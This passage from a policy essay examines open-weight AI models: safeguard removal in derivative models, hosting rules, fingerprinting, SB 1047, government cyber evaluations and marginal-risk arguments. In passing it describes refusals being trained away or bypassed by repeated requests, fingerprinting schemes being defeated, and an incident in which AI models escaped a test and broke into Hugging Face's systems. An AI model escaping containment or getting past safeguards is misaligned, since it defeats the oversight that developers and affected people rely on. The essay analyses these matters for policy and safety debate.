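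Hosting sites can act faster than courts, but removing an original leaves its copies in place. Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, often under other accounts or on other sites. However, three accounts had made 52 percent of those copies, so a site could remove a large share by acting against a few accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. Other accounts could replace it, and Michigan Public reports that the developer of the automated tool is preparing to keep it available if sites remove altered models.

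So far Hugging Face has mostly left these models up. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the site had flagged only 16.5 percent of them under its content policy, with an audience warning rather than removal. EU law gives the site little reason to do more, because it treats the uploader as the provider. From 1 January 2027, a California law called AB 853 will bar hosts from knowingly offering generative systems that lack required disclosures, according to the blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*. Those disclosures concern whether content is AI-generated, so the law doesn't require hosts to check whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

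### What happened with image models

Image models provide a longer record of how licences, hosting rules and criminal law work. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a licence that forbids using it to exploit or harm minors. Anyone who shares a derivative must pass that restriction on, and the licence expressly counts distilled models as derivatives. People still adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, reported that 20,254 AI-generated images had been posted on one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law.

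Hosting sites acted late. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained known abuse images, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safeguards. Runway took its copy off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from its payment processors.

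Individual offenders were directly liable under criminal law. British law has banned realistic fake images of child abuse since the 1990s, so prosecutors there did not need a new AI law or a breach of licence. American law is less settled. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing such images against a man accused of making them with Stable Diffusion, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing them went ahead. Also in February 2025, the British government proposed making it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to make abuse material. The offence would apply to an altered model even before anyone used it.

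This approach would be harder to apply to weapons. Abuse images are illegal in themselves, and offenders often share them, which gives police evidence to find. A person who uses an altered model to plan a biological attack may leave no visible trace until the attack. A ban on models designed for weapons work would help only if prosecutors could prove that purpose, and a general-purpose model with its refusals removed is not designed for any particular crime.

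### Tracing a harm to its source

Anyone who wants to hold the maker of a derivative model responsible must first establish which model caused the harm. If investigators seize a computer containing the model, they can compare the model's weights with those of published models. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the fine-tuned model remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. An offender can rearrange the weights without changing what the model does, but researchers have designed comparisons that account for this.

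If investigators can only send the model questions, they need a fingerprint that the developer planted in advance. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same ones. This can work even if fine-tuning removes some of the answers. Suppose there are 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each answer by luck. If the matches are independent, the chance of that model matching three or more is about 1 in 900,000.

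Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that fingerprints of this kind survived ordinary fine-tuning, but in 2025 Nasery and colleagues defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A fingerprint should therefore help most against people who don't try to remove it. Comparing weights doesn't work on a distilled model, because its weights are entirely new.

These methods also can't identify who altered or used the model, and a downloaded copy has no account records to check. The original developer is much easier to identify, since uploaders often include the parent model's name in the altered model's title. Better tracing could therefore make it easier to sue the original developer while leaving the person who removed the safeguards unknown.

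## Can a model with published weights meet the standard?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor or recall the copies, and it can't rely on its safeguards remaining in them. Some people conclude that no developer could publish a dangerous model and meet a standard like SB 1047's. Others think a developer could if the model added little to existing risks, or if the developer took every precaution that made a real difference. Still others think the question hardly matters because developers in other countries will publish comparable models anyway.

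### Would the duty amount to a ban?

David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, defended the strict view in *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* (2024). He called for a pause on new open releases until developers met a list of safety requirements and bad actors could no longer easily remove the protections.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that has a hazardous capability, as the April 2024 bill defined it. Somebody can then cheaply train away the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. After that, only an attacker's lack of skill, money or materials limits the harm. If the capability needed safeguards, the developer has in effect published it without any. The bill required developers to "refrain" from release if an unreasonable risk remained.

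This reasoning is sound for models that rely on refusals, but it would rule out fewer releases than it seems to. A developer could still publish a covered model of any size if the model qualified for the limited duty exemption. The developer could also leave the dangerous knowledge out of training, which works fairly well for biology. A court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable could also weigh what people would lose if the developer withheld the model.

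Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of the strict view in a statement of 27 July 2026 but rejected a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that they may be riskier than closed models because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If regulators then blocked the models that failed, the result would be a ban above a level of capability set by the tests.

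### How far open models trail closed ones

Government tests of open models have mostly measured hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many months the best open models were behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, the testers looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

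The evaluation used 70 short tasks. The 18 easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the 8 hardest are for experts with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

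The testers also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

From GLM-5.2's results, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot plan a long task, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The finding does not cover biology.

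The estimate also describes only past progress. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match those two models.

Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

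### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading closed models, which the agencies tested without their hosts' safeguards.

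One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Ten runs are too few to measure its reliability well, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 44 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least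 once.

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Their test network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route through it. The April 2024 bill set its threshold for cyberattacks at $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and these tests can't establish whether Kimi K3 could help someone cause that much.

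Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In CAISI's July run of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. The two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's run and Z.ai listed it at 24.4. Still, they suggest that an open model had nearly matched Mythos Preview, one of April's big jumps, on this test in about four months.

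Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Anyone with enough skill, computing power and practice environments could have started from the same weights. The July tests measured GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, so they did not show how good it could become at writing exploits within two months through further training. The April bill would have required a developer to account for such changes before release.

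### When people could do the harm anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a popular form of the marginal-risk argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that we should start by asking whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find through a search engine.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An assessor identifies a threat, then asks how serious it is and how well existing defences work without open models. The assessor then estimates what open models add and how hard that would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. For many kinds of misuse, the researchers found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications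 and Information Administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended continued monitoring.

The argument fits Learned Hand's test well. If an attacker can do the same harm with another tool, withholding a model deprives honest users of it without preventing any harm, so even a small burden is too much.

But this depends on how good the substitute is. A search engine can find a paper about a software flaw, but it can't write and test an exploit overnight. A hosted model may be able to do this but have classifiers that block such requests, as Claude Fable 5 does. An open model can therefore be months behind the best closed one and still be the most useful tool an attacker can easily get. Comparing Kimi K3 with closed models whose safeguards are switched off measures this lag well, but it is a poor measure of marginal risk.

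### A baseline that rises with each release

The best substitute for a new open model is usually the previous open model, so each release changes what the next one is compared with. The table makes this comparison using ExploitBench, and its last row is hypothetical.

| Open-weight model | Launched | Score | Gain over the best earlier model in the table | Gain over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
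| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | 22.2 points | 30.0 points |
| Next model | – | 58.0% | 3.6 points | 33.6 points |

The developer of the next model could truthfully say that it adds only 3.6 points, even though it would be more dangerous than GLM-5.3, which its developer thought risky enough to delay. Once one developer publishes a model that raises the risk substantially, every later developer can publish an equally dangerous model and claim that its marginal risk is small.

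The damage a release adds also depends on how much sooner it makes an ability available. Suppose that a certain hacking ability, once freely available, adds $10 million a month in expected damage. If a developer publishes three months before anyone else would have, its release adds about $30 million. If five developers have equivalent models ready in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release adds nothing, because the others would publish anyway. But if all five held back, they would prevent $120 million in expected damage a year.

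Courts have dealt with a similar excuse in negligence cases. When two carelessly started fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts generally hold each person who started one liable. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker may use only one of the five models, but it suggests that a court might not accept as a complete defence that the attacker could have used another developer's model.

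SB 1047 was inconsistent about whether a rival's release lowered the standard for other developers. Under the April text, it didn't. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a covered model, so a rival's covered model didn't trigger the exclusion. But a court might still have considered a rival's open model when deciding whether a developer had "materially" enabled the harm.

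A regulator could keep the idea of marginal risk and still prevent this drift by fixing the comparison at a certain date, as the table's last column does, or by setting an absolute limit that applies regardless of what others have published. A fixed comparison becomes less realistic over time, because a developer can't undo its rivals' releases by withholding its own model. An absolute limit avoids that problem only if it applies to the first developer to reach it.

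### Do partial safeguards count?

Supporters of SB 1047 pointed out in 2024 that the bill required reasonable precautions, not certainty. AISI wrote similarly about open models in 2026, saying that no current method guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially when combined.

Reasonable safeguards don't have to stop every attack, just as the law doesn't expect a shopkeeper to buy a lock that no burglar can pick. Developers can filter out of the training data much of the biology that a weapon-maker would need, and train the model to refuse harmful requests, which deters people who don't know how to remove the refusals. A trial period on the developer's own servers may also reveal a danger before the weights are published. Nvidia says in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".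 Safeguards on hosted models don't stop every attack either, so it would be unfair to demand perfection only from developers who publish weights.

The April bill, however, kept the duty to have reasonable safeguards separate from the bar on release. Partial measures could satisfy the safeguard duty and still leave too much risk for the developer to publish the model. Imperfect safeguards also protect better when the model is hosted than when its weights are published, because the host can notice an attack and close the account.

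The leading open models of 2026 fell far short of what partial measures could do. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work in the joint test. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

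CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing the refusals probably matters little for hacking, since the model already complied with the exploit tasks, but it could matter a great deal for biology.

A developer in this position would find it hard to argue that it had done everything reasonable. Better refusals in the published model would stop only unskilled users, but they would take little effort to add, and some competitors' models refuse more.

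### If foreign developers publish anyway

Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American duty to withhold dangerous weights would probably not have kept any of them off the internet. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them, and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

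In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Amodei objected that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Hedlin instead wants the United States to lead in building safer open models. He proposes that the government promise developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only when they deliver models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Closed developers could also sell others the right to distil their models.

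Hedlin's plan might give honest users a safer choice and spread better methods, and he hopes it would make an agreement with China easier. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because releasing a safe American model would leave any dangerous Chinese model available, and an attacker can pick the least protected one.

The prediction that others will publish anyway is also less certain than it sounds. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, and DeepSeek has since announced conditions for releasing its own weights. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons because it is in China's interest too. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

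Foreign releases affect how much an American duty can achieve and strengthen the case for better defences, but they don't settle whether a particular developer took reasonable care. A model that already exists abroad can lower the marginal risk of a new one. A model that might be published next year doesn't, because attackers can't use it yet.

### What attackers have done with open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools designed for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. One of the hacking tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European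 Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were easy to detect. Ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

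This is the best public evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show how much difference the open models make. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used hosted models through resellers. Removing the open models would have prevented few attacks if attackers could easily switch to resold access, but it could have prevented many if that access was expensive or hosts kept cutting it off.

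Other reports are even harder to interpret. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but an open-source agent can run on a closed model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks.

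Known cases of misuse are probably biased towards hosted models. A host can search its logs and report what it finds, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware leaves no such record. Investigators may find the attacker's software without learning which model it used.

There is hardly any evidence of this kind for biology. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as something that has not happened yet, and makes nine testable predictions about the first one. The absence of such an attack is reassuring about the models of the past few years, but it is not much evidence about stronger ones.

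### What people gain from open weights

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, had signed it when it was published on 24 July 2026. Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both have a commercial interest in whether open models are restricted.

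The signatories argued that open models let small firms and universities use advanced AI without training it from scratch, increase competition, and give customers control over their own data. They conceded that a developer can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that its developer missed.

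The letter contains no figures, but other evidence supports some of these claims. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. AISI also relies on open weights for some of its safety research. So do most studies of tamper resistance, because testing it requires changing the weights.

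An incident in July supports the claim about defence. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American AI models, but their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Vetted access to a closed model might have worked as well, but Hugging Face would have had to arrange it before the emergency. Z.ai also says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical.

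Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants tests to settle the question. The examples above come from software, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and fix a flaw. They are poor evidence about biology, where a defender may need a new vaccine.

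### Delaying release

Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, and Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

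noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the weights appeared on 25 August, after 11 days. Moonshot had planned the same interval for Kimi K3, so the length of the delay was not unusual. The restriction to verified users also loses most of its force once anyone can download the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would then be unable to control how people changed or used the model.

Eleven days is enough time for a first round of outside tests. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before the planned release of its weights. But they had time for only a few evaluations. Testing before release also reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to change its plans in response to the results.

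A delay would be more effective if it ended when a condition was met rather than on a set date. For example, a developer could use its model to search widely used software for flaws, report them, and publish the weights once most of the serious ones were fixed. The developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, which is probably why none of these companies promised to do this.

### Restricting downloads to vetted users

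A developer could also give the weights only to organisations it has checked, which could then adapt the model and keep their data private. But one leak would make the weights available to everyone, as happened after Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten recipients and 63 percent with 100. Vetted downloads are therefore better suited to a few laboratories with good security than to a large group of users. A larger group could use and fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, though they would give up some privacy and independence.

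Another option is to control the companies that rent out an open model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would take up 2,800 gigabytes, more than the memory of four servers with eight H100 chips each, so many people will use a hosting company rather than run the model themselves. The licence from Moonshot, its developer, already requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which could oblige them to run classifiers and close abusive accounts. This would not stop a well-equipped attacker with a private copy, and it would work less well for smaller models.

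### Publishing a model without its dangerous subjects

A developer can also keep the full model on its own servers and publish a version that never learned a dangerous subject, or one with the part that learned it deleted. Amodei mentioned research on such modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. For weapons-related biology, publishing such a version is the most convincing way to meet the standard, because it reduces what an attacker can get from the weights. The developer would still have to test how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

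Kimi K3 may have had a gap of this kind by accident. The US government has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and distilling the model would have yielded few answers to them.

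If that is the explanation, the gap may not last long. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score through further training, much of it on coding and long agentic tasks. A strong programming model can learn to hack by practising, so a developer can't rely on missing knowledge to limit a model's hacking ability the way it might in biology.

### Using the lag to prepare defences

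If open models will match today's best hacking abilities in a few months, defenders can use closed models in the meantime to find and fix flaws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this case in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had begun releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that open models only months behind the frontier were arriving. He expected the next of them to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". An industry letter published by OpenAI called on AI developers to give defenders access, money and training, especially for critical infrastructure with few resources.

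There are some signs that this is working. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But three weeks later the agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

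Software fixes protect only the organizations that install them. Suppose defenders need two months to find the important software flaws using a new closed model, and software companies need another month to fix them. If a comparable model with published weights comes out seven months after the closed one, hospitals and water companies have four months to install the updates. If it comes out after four months, they have only one. Many of them can't update that fast because they run old equipment or have to test every change first. Defenders also can't start preparing until they get the closed model, so they have less time if its developer gives them access late.

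In biology a lag of a few months would help much less. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A developer can't reasonably rely on a short delay, so its safeguards have to work before it publishes the weights.
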